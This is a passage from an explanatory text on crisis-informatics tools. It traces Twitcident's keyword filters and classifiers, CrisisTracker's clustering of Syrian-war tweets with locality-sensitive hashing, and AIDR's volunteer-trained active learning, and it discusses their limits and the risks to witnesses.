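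That is a lead over the published news, but the emergency services may have known much sooner. One early tweet, at 6:31 p.m., relayed a phone call to a newsroom about a collapsed tent and "mass casualties", so at least one journalist had the report half an hour before VRT published it. Other people had presumably called the emergency number. Terpstra and colleagues did not interview the Belgian crisis officials and found no tweets from them, so the study cannot show whether a duty officer using Twitcident would have learned anything new.

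It is also unclear whether the software would have found the earliest tweets without a human reader. Twitcident's damage filter searched for forms of five words: "damage", "devastate", "collapse", "destroy" and "ravage". The study printed four of the first damage reports in English translation:

| Time | Report | Length in characters | Contains a damage word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:22 p.m. | Tents on the campsite are blowing away | 41 | No |
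| 6:25 p.m. | The Chateau has blown away; the writer is sheltering in a toilet | 104 | No |
| 6:27 p.m. | The writer has just escaped from a ragged tent | 62 | No |
| 6:31 p.m. | A caller has told a newsroom that the Chateau has collapsed | 113 | Yes |

Only the last contains one of the five words, and it came 30 minutes before the VRT report instead of 40. The original wording may contain a match that doesn't appear in the translation. Still, people watching a tent fly off tend to write that it is flying off rather than use newspaper words like "devastate".

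**Location.** About 1,500 tweets, or 1 per cent of the collection, carried coordinates. Of those sent in the first 15 minutes after the storm struck, 77 per cent came from the festival site. An hour later the share had fallen to 4 per cent, as the news spread across Belgium and the Netherlands. A map of these tweets could therefore have located the festival site at first, but it would soon have shown mainly where people were talking about the storm.

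Rumours that people had died began at 6:52 p.m. Twenty minutes later, an account that had never mentioned Pukkelpop posted "BREAKING NEWS" of serious injuries and deaths. People asked for a source and got none, and about 30 per cent of the 60 retweets questioned the claim. Starting at 7:37 p.m., journalists confirmed several deaths, and tweets about casualties then rose to 256 a minute.

Terpstra and colleagues concluded that social norms on Twitter stop unverified information about delicate topics from spreading. One evening is weak evidence for that, and their own data include a counterexample: people retweeted the report of "mass casualties" 119 times. The announcement that people doubted also turned out to be correct, so an official who took the doubts as a sign of falsehood would have been wrong. Twitcident had no rumour filter to help with this. It collected details about each author,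 such as the number of followers, but left users to judge who was trustworthy.

### The rule against short tweets

The keyword filter's 100-character minimum seems dangerous given these reports. In translation, two of the four early damage reports, including the first, are too short to pass it, as are three of the four pre-storm warnings that Terpstra and colleagues printed. "The camping tents are blowing away" is clear on its own, and people running for shelter usually write short messages.

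The Dutch originals may differ in length. In 2015 the company's staff had to judge whether tweets were relevant to a client that wanted to detect earthquakes. One relevant tweet, "Leek wel even een hele kleine aardbeving .." ("That seemed like a very small earthquake"), is 43 characters long in Dutch.

Abel and colleagues gave no reason for the minimum tweet length. Presumably longer tweets are more likely to contain something of substance, which may be true on average in a general collection. In a disaster, though, the minimum would remove some of the most direct testimony before anyone could see it. The semantic filter had no such rule, and the Pukkelpop researchers evidently worked without one, since they could read the short tweets. A safer design would let a classifier learn how much length matters for each purpose, and a later redesign of Twitcident included tweet length among its proposed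 features.

### From incidents to permanent monitoring

By the summer of 2012, Stronkman was presenting Twitcident as a tool for the police. *Twitcident* (Stronkman, 2012), a set of slides, describes its use in Utrecht on Queen's Day, a national holiday. The system collected 62,491 tweets in 24 hours and made it easy to find about 200 relevant ones, some of which concerned hooligans or a risk to the royal family. Police visited suspects as a result, so officers did act on the output, which is less clear for the Haiti map. But Stronkman was promoting the product and did not report how many relevant tweets the system missed or how many visits were to harmless people.

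Twitcident's design changed as customers began to pay for the system. De Jong (2015) explained in a master's thesis partly supervised by Stronkman, *Enhancing Real-Time Twitter Filtering and Classification using a Semi-Automatic Dynamic Machine Learning*, that pager messages were no longer the main trigger. Clients such as the police already had that information and had often sent it out themselves. They wanted to hear about things that nobody had reported to them.

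Each client now had a permanent monitor with its own topics. Police in the province of Limburg watched for burglaries, firearms and fires. The national railway company wanted to know where passengers could not find a seat, and ProRail, which maintains the tracks, used tweets about snow and frost to anticipate frozen switches. Another monitor covered earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen. The screen showed a grid of places and topics, and a cell turned orange and then red as the number of matching tweets grew.

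The grid used a simpler method than the one Abel and colleagues had published. CrowdSense staff wrote a list of keywords and a list of excluded words for each topic, and the system assigned a tweet to a topic if it contained at least one keyword and no excluded words. De Jong showed how poorly this could work using data from Haren, a town in Groningen where thousands of young people rioted in September 2012 after a girl's birthday invitation spread on Facebook. TNO had collected 740,421 tweets about the riot and labelled 5,664 of them. Only 19 per cent of the labelled tweets were relevant, even though the staff already knew what had happened when they chose the keywords.

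Part of the trouble was that ordinary words have many uses. One topic was meant for reports of people throwing things at the police, so its keywords included objects that rioters throw. The list did not include flowerpots, which one witness reported flying. It did include "fiets" ("bicycle"), which matched 164 labelled tweets, but only four were relevant. Most of the others came from people who were cycling somewhere. "Haren" is also the Dutch word for "hair", so the fire topic collected complaints about candles and curling irons. In Limburg, the word for "shoot" brought in football reports and tweets containing the Dutch for "hurry up". A program that matches single words cannot tell these uses apart, and longer word lists bring in more unrelated uses.

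### De Jong's classifier and its F2 scores

De Jong replaced the keyword match with a classifier. He proposed 70 features that might help it classify tweets, and built 48 of them. They included whether keywords occurred in combination, whether a news outlet had posted the tweet and how many similar tweets had preceded it. He preferred to judge the results by F2 because he thought it worse to miss a relevant tweet than to show some irrelevant ones.

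CrowdSense staff labelled four sets of tweets for the test:

| Topic | Tweets | Relevant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (Limburg police) | 600 | 103 | 17% |
| Earthquakes (Groningen) | 705 | 110 | 16% |
| Rail failures and delays | 629 | 304 | 48% |
| Seats on trains | 629 | 35 | 6% |

De Jong used the same kind of test as the researchers who classified the Haiti messages, but divided the tweets into ten parts instead of five. The two best types of classifier were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a program that learns if-then rules. The random forest had higher precision and the rule learner had higher recall. F2 scores ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 and were on average 30 per cent better than those of the existing keyword filter. The improvement was large for earthquakes and rail delays and slight for fires and train seats. In some cases the keyword filter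 had higher recall, so an agency that needed to catch every relevant tweet might have done worse by switching.

Scores would probably be lower in daily use. The sets are small, and the one for rail delays contained many automatic announcements, which a classifier can easily recognise by their standard wording. Above all, de Jong selected the tweets so that the sets would contain enough relevant ones. In a live stream, the base rate (the share of messages that belong to the category sought) is far lower.

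Precision falls sharply when relevant tweets are rarer, as a rough calculation shows. A classifier that found 82 of the 103 relevant tweets in the fire set and raised 35 false alarms would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.80 and an F2 of about 0.78, which is within de Jong's range. It would have wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the irrelevant tweets. On Queen's Day about 200 of 62,491 tweets were relevant. With the same error rates, the classifier would find about 160 of them and raise nearly 4,400 false alarms, giving a precision of less than 0.04. The real result would probably be better, since much of a live stream is plainly irrelevant and easier to reject than the tweets in a selected test set. Even so, a control room cannot work out how many false alarms to expect from an F2 measured on a set where one tweet in six is relevant.

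### The pilot in an emergency response room

None of these tests included the people who dispatch ambulances and fire engines. Boersma, Diks and colleagues studied a pilot of Twitcident in an emergency response room in *From Reactive to Proactive Use of Social Media in Emergency Response*. Police, fire and ambulance staff work together in such rooms, and each of the 25 safety regions the Netherlands has had since 2007 must have access to one. The hope was that social media would give early warning of unrest and improve the *common operational picture*, the services' shared account of an incident.

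The system did not fully meet these expectations. Staff found it hard to make sense of the data, and managers had not planned the project properly. Boersma and colleagues recommended that staff develop new routines for handling such data and that managers involve more people in learning from the trial.

This agrees with what de Jong noticed at CrowdSense. He wrote that even the clients' own operators struggled to judge whether a tweet was relevant, and the staff who labelled his test sets often disagreed with one another. If people who know the product well cannot agree on relevance, a dispatcher who is also handling emergency calls will hardly find it easier. A better classifier would shorten the dispatcher's list, but it would not settle who should check an unconfirmed tweet about a fire, or whether a crew should leave before anyone has checked it. Palen and Liu had raised the same problem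 in 2007.

TU Delft says on its project page that emergency services such as the Dutch police have used the technology successfully, but gives no measurements. Both accounts may be true, since police officers searching for threats before a public holiday have hours to read 200 tweets, while a response room has minutes.

### What became of Twitcident

Twitcident is now called PublicSonar, according to Engage Knowledge Platform, an online catalogue of tools for emergencies. CrowdSense went on to sell the product to police forces, municipalities and first responders. In HSD Foundation's *How PublicSonar Transformed into a Scale-up at the HSD Campus* (2020), the chief executive, Sjors van den Dries, traced the company's origin to the Pukkelpop storm and the question of whether tweets could have led to better safety decisions there. By then the company had grown from five full-time employees to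 more than 17, and most of its clients were in the public sector.

In March 2024 PublicSonar was bought by Maltego, a Munich company whose investigation software is popular with police forces and intelligence analysts. Maltego (2024) announced that PublicSonar would add real-time monitoring and public safety to its range. In July it renamed the product Maltego Monitor, which it now markets to corporations as well as government agencies and law enforcement.

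The product began as a search triggered by a pager message and now does much more. According to Maltego's release notes, it also collects data from Telegram, TikTok, WhatsApp, Bluesky and other services, transcribes the speech in videos, and includes an AI assistant called Echo. It still relies largely on keywords that users choose. In August 2026 Maltego added an operator that matches two words only when they occur close together, to reduce noise in long messages. De Jong had described a similar problem 11 years earlier, in which a tweet about breaking a tooth matched the burglary topic because the Dutch words for "break" and "in" both appeared somewhere in it.

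The notes also record problems that would matter most in a disaster. The software can automatically pause a user's monitoring when it has collected too many messages in one day, and since April 2024 it has notified the user when this happens. In September 2026 Maltego fixed a fault that allowed a surge of messages from X to overload the system. The same update restored a missing banner that tells users when they have used up their X data quota. Without that banner, an operator who saw no new messages could have concluded that nothing was happening.

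## CrisisTracker: grouping tweets into stories during the Syrian civil war

CrisisTracker, an open-source web platform, collected tweets about the Syrian civil war and grouped those on the same event into a "story", so that an analyst could open one entry instead of reading hundreds of versions of the same news. It could not start from a single incident with a known place and starting time, as Twitcident did with the fire in Moerdijk, because in 2012 Syrians were reporting shelling, killings and shortages from many towns at once. Few foreign journalists could enter the country to check these reports. Jakob Rogstadius, a doctoral student at the Madeira Interactive Technologies Institute in Portugal, led the development with partners at the University of Oulu in Finland and at IBM Research.

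### From keywords to stories

CrisisTracker collected tweets that contained keywords chosen by an operator. It compared the words in each new tweet with those in earlier tweets. If it found a close match, it added the new tweet to the same story as the earlier one. Otherwise it started a new story. Because this method, called clustering, groups tweets by similarity, the program could start without any labelled messages.

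Patrick Meier, formerly of Ushahidi, described CrisisTracker's screens in a post on his blog, iRevolutions. A list of stories appeared below a map, with the most popular at the top. Clicking on a story about an explosion in Damascus brought up its tweets, the first tweet to report the explosion and the number of people who had tweeted about it. The program ranked stories by "size", which depended on how many original tweets a story contained and how many users had shared them.

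Volunteers called curators then edited the stories. They marked where the event had happened, chose a category such as "deaths" or "request/need", and tagged the people and organisations involved. They could also hide stories unrelated to the war and remove tweets that didn't belong in a story. The program suggested related stories, and curators could merge those about the same event.

Twitcident used software to identify names and places, and the software sometimes got them wrong. CrisisTracker relied on human curators, who would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a story had no location or category until someone had opened it.

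### How the program finds similar tweets

During its main trial, CrisisTracker collected an average of 446,000 tweets a day. Comparing every tweet with every other would have been impractical, because that many tweets form about 99 billion pairs. CrisisTracker avoided most of these comparisons with *locality-sensitive hashing*, a method that tends to give similar items the same short code. Saša Petrović and his colleagues had proposed using it in 2010 to find the first tweet about an event. *Sub-Story Detection in Twitter with Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2016) explains the method plainly.

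Take four invented tweets. The program ignores very common words such as "the" and compares the others:

| | Tweet | Words compared |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loud explosion by the Damascus courthouse | loud, explosion, Damascus, courthouse |
| B | Huge explosion at Damascus courthouse | huge, explosion, Damascus, courthouse |
| C | Bomb has hit the law courts | bomb, hit, law, courts |
| D | Damascus courthouse reopens on Sunday | Damascus, courthouse, reopens, Sunday |

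The usual measure of likeness is *cosine similarity*. In its simplest form, which gives every word equal weight, it is:

similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in one tweet × words in the other)

Each tweet here has four words, so the similarity is the number of shared words divided by four. A and B share three words, so their similarity is 0.75.

To make the codes, the program gives every word a random positive or negative number and adds up the numbers for each tweet. If "loud" gets 0.4, "explosion" −1.1, "Damascus" 0.9 and "courthouse" 0.6, tweet A totals 0.8. A positive total becomes the digit 1 and a negative total becomes 0. Tweets A and B share most of their words, so they usually get the same digit. The program repeats this with new random numbers until it has a code of, say, eight digits, and puts tweets with identical codes in the same bucket. It then compares a new tweet only with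 the others in its bucket.

One unlucky digit is enough to separate two similar tweets. The program therefore keeps several sets of buckets, each with its own random numbers, and looks in all of them. The chance that two tweets share at least one bucket depends on the angle whose cosine is their similarity. With eight digits and 20 sets of buckets, it is:

p = 1 − angle ÷ 180°

chance = 1 − (1 − p⁸)²⁰

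| Pair | Shared words | Similarity | Chance of sharing a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.75 | 93% |
| A and D | 2 | 0.50 | 55% |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 8% |

When two tweets land in the same bucket, the program calculates their actual similarity and groups them only if it exceeds a threshold, so A and C are not grouped even if they share a bucket by chance. About one time in 14, A and B never share a bucket, and the program doesn't compare them. But the method limits the number of comparisons. If each bucket holds at most 50 tweets, a new tweet needs no more than 1,000 comparisons however long the program has been running, and a day's tweets need at most 446 million instead of 99 billion. These settings are for illustration and are not CrisisTracker's own.

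Hashing makes the grouping fast, but its quality is still limited by the comparison of words. A, B and C report the same explosion, and D is about something else. With a threshold of 0.6, the program puts A and B together and leaves C out. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 wrongly adds D and still leaves out C. No threshold gives the right answer, because C has no word in common with A or B. *Real-time Event Detection in Massive Streams* (Petrović, 2012) treats this "vocabulary mismatch" as one of the major problems in detecting events and reduces it by telling the program which words are paraphrases of each other. More recently, *Combining Supervised and Unsupervised Learning to Detect and Semantically Aggregate Crisis-Related Twitter* (Kersten, Bongard and Klan) grouped tweets by meaning instead. In Syria the mismatch must have been severe, since an Arabic tweet and an English one about the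 same explosion may share nothing but a number or a hashtag. Curators who noticed such splits could repair them by merging the stories.

Grouping tweets by shared words can also bring together tweets that contradict each other, such as "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed". *Using semantic clustering to support situation awareness on Twitter* (2018) proposes grouping messages that are consistent with one another into "world views", each a possible account of what is happening. But an analyst checking a rumour may find it more useful to see the claim and the denial side by side, as CrisisTracker would often have shown them.

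### Eight days in 2012

*CrisisTracker* (Rogstadius, Vukovic and colleagues, 2013) reports an eight-day pilot in 2012. The system handled 446,000 tweets a day, about 45 times what Mission 4636's volunteers had handled at their busiest in Haiti. Meier promoted the pilot as a deployment of the Standby Task Force, a network of digital volunteers, and advised on managing the crowd. Syria Tracker, a volunteer project that had been documenting killings in Syria since 2011, helped make the pilot realistic and safe, and used the system in its own daily monitoring. The researchers assessed the system using usage data and feedback from 48 people, including disaster experts and volunteer curators.

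The experts liked the speed and the overview. In *CrisisTracker*, an article for the Huffington Post, Rogstadius quotes an incident commander who expected the stories to appear ahead of CNN and the BBC. The commander said that someone in that job would learn of something in "two to three hours versus six to eight". A specialist in geographic information systems said that users could see where people were moving and how that related to the fighting, and could almost predict where food or water would run short. Analysts also told Rogstadius that the stories helped them judge rumours early and from a distance, and compare the two sides' accounts.

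These remarks are encouraging, but Rogstadius chose them for an article that followed a prize from the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) and the foundation Humanity United. The commander's four-hour lead was also a forecast. Testing it would have required recording when each story appeared in CrisisTracker and when the same news reached the broadcasters. At the Pukkelpop festival, the lead was about 40 minutes. It might well be longer in a country with few reporters, and Petrović's comparison of Twitter with news agencies found that Twitter was first with some events and carried others that the agencies never reported. Still, one user's expectation is weak evidence for a lead of four hours.

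Users' main complaint was that CrisisTracker had too little automation. Rogstadius conceded that manual curation takes too much work when a disaster lasts for weeks, months or years, and Meier made the same criticism more bluntly.

### The hours of work

Rogstadius estimated that 10 to 100 curators, each working 30 minutes a day (5 to 50 hours in total), could keep up with the roughly 400,000 tweets that arrived daily.

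Reading every tweet would take far longer. If a tweet has 20 words and a volunteer reads 240 words a minute, each tweet takes five seconds. Reading the pilot's 446,000 daily tweets would then take about 620 hours, or some 1,240 volunteers working half an hour each. At two seconds a tweet, it would still take nearly 250 hours. By this estimate, CrisisTracker reduced the work by a factor of between 12 and 124.

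Whether the curators were keeping up depends on how many stories there were. A curator has to read a few of the tweets, find the place on a map and choose a category. If that takes two minutes, 50 hours is enough for 1,500 stories and 5 hours for only 150. To cover all 446,000 tweets with 1,500 stories, the average story would have to contain about 300 tweets. Some certainly contained more, but most items on Twitter get hardly any retweets, so there must also have been a great many stories of one or two tweets. For a sense of scale, *Reuters News Tracer*, a later system that also represents each event as a cluster of tweets, produced 140,723 clusters labelled as disasters from around the world in December 2016, according to *"Breaking" Disasters* (2017). That is about 4,500 a day, which would take 150 hours to curate at two minutes each.

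The estimate is therefore believable only if it refers to keeping up with the larger stories. Rogstadius more or less says this when he writes that the volunteers' job was to annotate "important stories". He also argues that the workload grows with the disaster rather than with the number of people on social media, because a thousand extra retweets of one explosion still make one story. This is right for retweets, but people who join Twitter also add stories to the list by writing about things nobody else has mentioned and by describing known events in new words.

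The pilot lasted eight days, so it did not show how long volunteers would keep working. During the Haiti response, the Boston team was tiring by the third week. At Rogstadius's rates, a year of curation would take between 1,800 and 18,000 hours, and the Syrian war lasted more than a decade.

### What the ranking leaves out

If curators can deal with only the top of the list, its order matters a great deal. Rogstadius explained the ranking to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He said that a computer can estimate how important a piece of information is, and to whom, from who shares it and how many people do, without understanding what it is about. The method works in any language and from the first minute. Counting users instead of tweets also makes it harder for one spammer to push a message up the list, as Meier noticed.

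But the program measures how much attention a story gets. Suppose 5,000 people share a video of an explosion in Damascus, and three people in a small town write that the clinic has run out of insulin. The explosion goes to the top, although by then every news desk has it and there may be little left for a relief agency to do about it. The insulin shortage, which an agency could act on, sits thousands of places lower. Similarly, before the Pukkelpop storm, a musician's joke about the weather drowned out the few real warnings.

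Wide sharing is not good evidence that a report is true. A video retweeted five thousand times is still one witness's account, and people who share a false report to deny it also make its story larger. In a war, one side's claims may spread further because it has more supporters online. *Syria's Socially Mediated Civil War* (Lynch, Freelon and Aday, 2014) discusses activists, citizen journalists and the competing narratives around the conflict. CrisisTracker showed the first tweet in each story, which at least made it easier to trace a claim to its source.

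Instead of relying on the ranking, an analyst could filter stories by category or place, for example to see only requests for help from one province. But a story had a category and a place only after a curator had added them, and curators started with the big stories. The filter, like the ranking, would have missed the clinic because its story was small. Searching by keyword or time did not depend on the curators, but the analyst would have needed to know to search for insulin.

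Some small reports never reached the list. Fred Morstatter, Jürgen Pfeffer and their colleagues compared tweets from the region around Syria that they had collected through Twitter's free streaming API with the complete set, which Twitter sold. Meier summarised the results on iRevolutions. Over four weeks from December 14, 2011, the free service delivered 528,592 of 1,280,344 tweets. The daily share averaged 43.5 per cent and fell when activity rose. If CrisisTracker lost tweets at that rate and at random, it would have missed a report in a single tweet more than half the time, a report in five separate tweets about 6 per cent of the time, and a report in ten tweets almost never. A town under an internet blackout sends few tweets, so its reports were the most likely to be missed.

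### Syria Tracker and the danger to witnesses

Syria Tracker had other sources besides CrisisTracker, which made these gaps less serious. A handful of Syrian activists in the United States ran the project as volunteers. They received eyewitness reports through an Ushahidi map, followed the news with an adapted version of HealthMap (a program for detecting disease outbreaks), and used CrisisTracker to monitor Twitter. Taha Kass-Hout, the physician who founded the project, told Communications of the ACM that Ushahidi depended on its crowd and was hard to scale up to an event as large as the Syrian war, while HealthMap handled Twitter poorly and needed better support for Arabic.

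Verification took much longer than collection. In early 2012, before the pilot, Syria Tracker needed one to three days to check a report and put it on the map. Its volunteers compared each report with other sources and removed duplicates, and they had found video or photographs for almost 90 per cent of the killings they listed. Alhinnawi (2016), writing for the project in *Report from Syria*, said that it published only 6 per cent of the reports it received, because the rest were duplicates or could not be verified. CrisisTracker could quickly show an analyst that people were talking about an explosion, but somebody still had to establish that it had happened. USAID used Syria Tracker's data in its maps of Syria, and Alhinnawi lists United Nations agencies among the users, though nobody has separated CrisisTracker's contribution from that of the other sources.

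According to Alhinnawi, thousands of Syrians risked their lives to save others and to tell the world what was happening. Syria Tracker published security instructions for people sending reports from inside the country, and linked to a guide in English and Arabic on protecting their identity online and on the phone. Such advice does not help someone who posts a tweet for friends and does not know that a program in another country has collected it.

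Collecting a witness's tweets could put that person in more danger, even though the tweets are already public.

One eyewitness's tweet is hard to find among hundreds of thousands of others. CrisisTracker displayed the first tweet about each event, and volunteers added the event's location. This helps relief workers, but it would also help a security officer or a militia looking for the person who filmed a checkpoint. Deleting the tweet may not remove copies that others have already collected. Publishing names and phone numbers, as Ushahidi did in Haiti, could have got someone killed in Syria.

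The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) Crisis Tracker, an unrelated project that maps the rebel group's attacks in Central Africa, leaves the most sensitive information out of its public data, as Meier reported on iRevolutions. A tool like CrisisTracker could likewise show exact locations and original authors only to trusted users. That would make it harder for outsiders to check a story, but protecting witnesses' lives is more important.

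### Why it did not catch on

Before the pilot, Meier thought CrisisTracker might be the platform crisis mappers had been waiting for. In an epilogue he later added to his post, he wrote that the main problem was that the tool was "still too manual". It had no machine learning and had been tried only on Syria, which might explain why it had not gained traction among humanitarian organisations. Meier was not neutral, since he worked at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, which developed AIDR, a system built around machine learning. But Rogstadius, whom HuffPost lists as a research associate at the same institute, had reached much the same view of manual curation.

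Meier had also given Communications of the ACM a different explanation. He said that humanitarian organisations' decision-making leaves no room for unorthodox sources, and that they struggle to act even on credible data. He expected them to be more willing to use such sources where they had little access, as in Syria. If he was right, automating the curators' work would reduce the labour needed to run CrisisTracker but would not give agencies any more reason to use it.

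IBM came to the same conclusion about volunteers with its Australian Crisis Tracker, a separate tool with a similar name. It followed OzCrisis Tracker, a system launched in 2011 in which volunteers sorted tweets into events and placed them on a map. Strategic Study India's *Using social media to inform and help citizens during disasters* (2014) quotes the project's leader, Chris Butler, on the need to end the "high dependency on this volunteer interaction". *Harnessing Twitter and Instagram for disaster management* describes how the new tool grouped tweets into events, then located and categorised each event and added pictures from Instagram. The Australian Red Cross tried it during the 2013–14 bushfire season.

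The next version of CrisisTracker still relied on volunteers, but the program learned from their annotations how to annotate further messages itself. Rogstadius (2017) says in his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing disaster situational awareness through scalable curation of social media*, that this combination can raise processing capacity by several orders of magnitude. It could also help analysts find reports that were ranked low. A classifier processes the three tweets about the clinic along with the 5,000 about the explosion. If it labels the three as a request for help, an analyst can find them under that label before any volunteer has opened the story.

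## AIDR: training a classifier while the disaster unfolds

AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response) uses a classifier to do most of the annotation that CrisisTracker's volunteers did by hand. Digital volunteers label a small sample of the tweets about a disaster while it is still going on. The classifier learns from their labels and sorts the other tweets as they arrive. Muhammad Imran, Carlos Castillo, Patrick Meier and other researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) built the system with Jakob Rogstadius, CrisisTracker's developer, and released it as free, open-source software.

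Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues (2013) named this kind of design *crowdsourced stream processing* in *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems*. In stream processing, a program handles each item as it arrives, because there is too much data to store and go back over. Crowdsourcing divides a job into small tasks for many people. A system that combines the two usually gives people only a small part of the stream so that they do not hold up the rest.

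### Too many tweets for people, too much variety for software

Imran and colleagues worked out how many people it would take to label every tweet. In an earlier project, reliable paid workers took about nine seconds to sort a tweet into one of six categories, so each could label about 400 an hour. If three people label each tweet, 3,000 people can label 400,000 tweets an hour. But after a typhoon struck the Philippines in November 2013, the number of digital volunteers peaked at 500. At the same speed, and with three people still labeling each tweet, they could label about 1,100 tweets a minute. Hurricane Sandy's peak of 16,000 tweets a minute would have needed about 7,200 people working without a pause.

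Outside such peaks, a large crowd might cope for a while. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (Nazer, Xue and colleagues, 2017) cites a rate of 1,200 tweets a minute from Tokyo after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, close to what 500 people could label. But the labelers would have to keep going for hours or days, and Imran and colleagues point out that people who label for long periods make more mistakes and eventually leave.

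Software is fast enough but needs examples to learn from, and examples from an earlier disaster worked badly. When the QCRI team trained a classifier on tweets about the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, and tested it on tweets about Sandy, its AUC was 0.52, against 0.50 for random scoring. The team also suggested that a classifier trained on tweets about the 2009 H1N1 flu might make mistakes in a MERS outbreak, because people can catch MERS from camels, which had played no part in the H1N1 epidemic. AIDR therefore collects new labels for each disaster.

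### From keywords to a classifier

A user starts by entering keywords or hashtags, or marking a region on a map, and can limit the collection to certain languages. The user then defines a set of categories, such as "infrastructure damage" and "donations", and writes a short description of each for the volunteers. *AIDR* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) divides the rest of the work among three components. The collector receives matching tweets through Twitter's streaming API, the trainer shows some of them to volunteers to label on a web page, and the tagger learns from the labels and classifies the stream.

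Before choosing tweets for the volunteers, AIDR removes duplicates. About a third of the tweets collected after the Joplin tornado were retweets, and about half of the others were nearly identical to another tweet. Imran, Castillo and colleagues explain the procedure in *Coordinating Human and Machine Intelligence to Classify Microblog Communications in Crises* (2014). AIDR removes the "RT" and user name that mark a retweet and replaces every web address with the same placeholder. It then compares the tweet's words with those of the last 50 tweets, using the Jaccard similarity that Twitcident applied to its incident profiles. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.5, the new tweet counts as a duplicate.

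Suppose one tweet reads "Bridge on Mill Road has collapsed" and the next reads "Bridge on Mill Road has collapsed, two people trapped". They share six words and contain nine different words between them, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. The program treats the second tweet as a duplicate, although it contains the more urgent news. The harm is limited because this step only decides which tweets volunteers label, and the classifier still processes the second one. But volunteers can't use that tweet to train the classifier to recognize "trapped" as important.

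For each tweet, the program lists the single words and the pairs of neighbouring words, known as unigrams and bigrams. One of the papers also mentions parts of speech. There are far too many words and pairs to learn from a few hundred examples, so in their experiments the team kept the 500 with the highest *information gain*. This measures how much it helps, when guessing a tweet's label, to know whether a word is in the tweet:

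information gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

If half of 100 labelled tweets are informative, the label of any one of them is as uncertain as a coin toss, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose that "collapsed" occurs in 20 of the tweets, 18 of which are informative. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits among those 20 and 0.97 bits among the other 80, of which 32 are informative. The weighted average is 0.87 bits, so the gain from knowing whether a tweet contains "collapsed" is 0.13 bits. If a word such as "tonight" occurred equally often in informative and other tweets, its gain would be zero and the program would ignore it.

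AIDR uses a random forest, the type of classifier that had the highest precision in de Jong's tests of Twitcident. Each decision tree learns from a random selection of the labelled tweets and considers a random selection of the words, so the trees make different mistakes. The team's experiments used ten trees. AIDR sets aside 20 per cent of the labels as a test set and trains on the rest. After every 50 new training labels, it builds a new forest, which replaces the old one while tweets continue to arrive.

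The classifier attaches a category and a confidence score to each tweet, and users can download the results or connect them to a map. A newer version of CrisisTracker used AIDR's output so its users could select, for instance, only reports of violence.

Most tweets pass through AIDR without anyone reading them. Imran and colleagues chose this design so that the stream would keep moving when no volunteers were available. They also describe a slower design, in which a person checks every item before it leaves the system, for cases where quality has to be guaranteed. A rescue service might want that check for tweets labelled as calls for help but not for general news about the storm.

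### Which tweets the volunteers see

Volunteers can label only a small share of the stream, so it matters which tweets they get. The simplest method is to pick tweets at random, which the team calls passive learning. In *active learning*, the program picks the tweets whose labels are likely to improve the classifier most, usually those with scores closest to the boundary between two categories. AIDR picks only from the latest tweets because it keeps just a short list in memory.

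AIDR sends a tweet to the volunteers if the classifier's confidence is 65 per cent or lower, according to Meier's walk-through of the system, *Wish you had a better way to make sense of Twitter* (2014), on his blog iRevolutions. Here are five invented tweets about a tornado, with the votes of a ten-tree forest that detects reports of damage. For simplicity, the confidence is the share of trees that voted for the winning label.

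| Tweet | Trees voting "damage" | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof torn off the high school on Oak Street | 9 | Damage | 90% |
| Praying for everyone in town tonight | 0 | Not damage | 100% |
| No power south of the river, poles across the road | 6 | Damage | 60% |
| This storm has wrecked my weekend | 5 | Tie | 50% |
| Grandma's street is just gone | 2 | Not damage | 80% |

AIDR would send the volunteers the third and fourth tweets, or only the fourth if they had time for one. From their answers, the program would learn that "poles across the road" describes damage and that "wrecked" doesn't always. It would learn little from the first two tweets because it already classifies them correctly.

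The fifth tweet is the worrying one because the classifier has misclassified it with 80 per cent confidence, so nobody will see it or correct it. Active learning selects cases that are hard for the current classifier, but it can miss whole kinds of message that the classifier has learned to reject. Random selection would pick such a tweet from time to time, so an operator who cared about unusual reports would probably do best to mix the two methods.

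### When volunteers disagree

Each tweet goes to three volunteers, because any one of them may misread it or click on the wrong button. By default, AIDR accepts a label once two of the three agree, according to Imran and Castillo (2014) in *Volunteer-powered Automatic Classification of Social Media Messages for Public Health in AIDR*. Suppose two volunteers label the tweet about power and poles "infrastructure damage" and the other labels it "caution and advice". The classifier learns it as infrastructure damage. If one of the first two had chosen "not relevant" instead, no label would have a majority, and the classifier would learn nothing from the tweet.

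Meier describes a stricter rule, under which all three volunteers must agree, and the team's experiments with paid workers also required three to agree. The choice of rule makes a big difference. Assume that there are only two categories, that every volunteer has the same chance of being right and that they make their mistakes independently:

| Chance that each volunteer is right | Two of three: tweets labelled | Two of three: labels correct | All three: tweets labelled | All three: labels correct |
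|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 52% | 98% |
| 60% | 100% | 65% | 28% | 77% |

Requiring unanimity gives cleaner labels but wastes much of the volunteers' work, especially on difficult tweets. It also works poorly with active learning, which selects ambiguous tweets for volunteers to label. In the second row, requiring unanimity would discard 72 per cent of those tweets. *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* describes a better arrangement, in which the program collects more labels only for tweets on which the first few volunteers disagree.

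### A replay of the Joplin tornado

To test AIDR, Imran and colleagues replayed 206,764 tweets with the hashtag #joplin from the 2011 tornado. They had 4,000 labels from paid workers, who had judged whether a tweet was informative, meaning that it concerned the disaster and would interest a broad audience. Purely personal or unrelated tweets counted as not informative. A program supplied these labels in place of live volunteers.

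AIDR could process at least 500 tweets a second, nearly twice Sandy's peak rate of about 270. The delay was in the tens of milliseconds, not counting the time people need to label tweets. When tweets arrived faster than AIDR could handle them, it discarded some to keep the delay short. The team considered this acceptable because so many tweets repeat one another. But at 600 tweets a second, one in six would be lost, and as with the gaps in CrisisTracker's data, reports posted by only one person would be the most likely to disappear.

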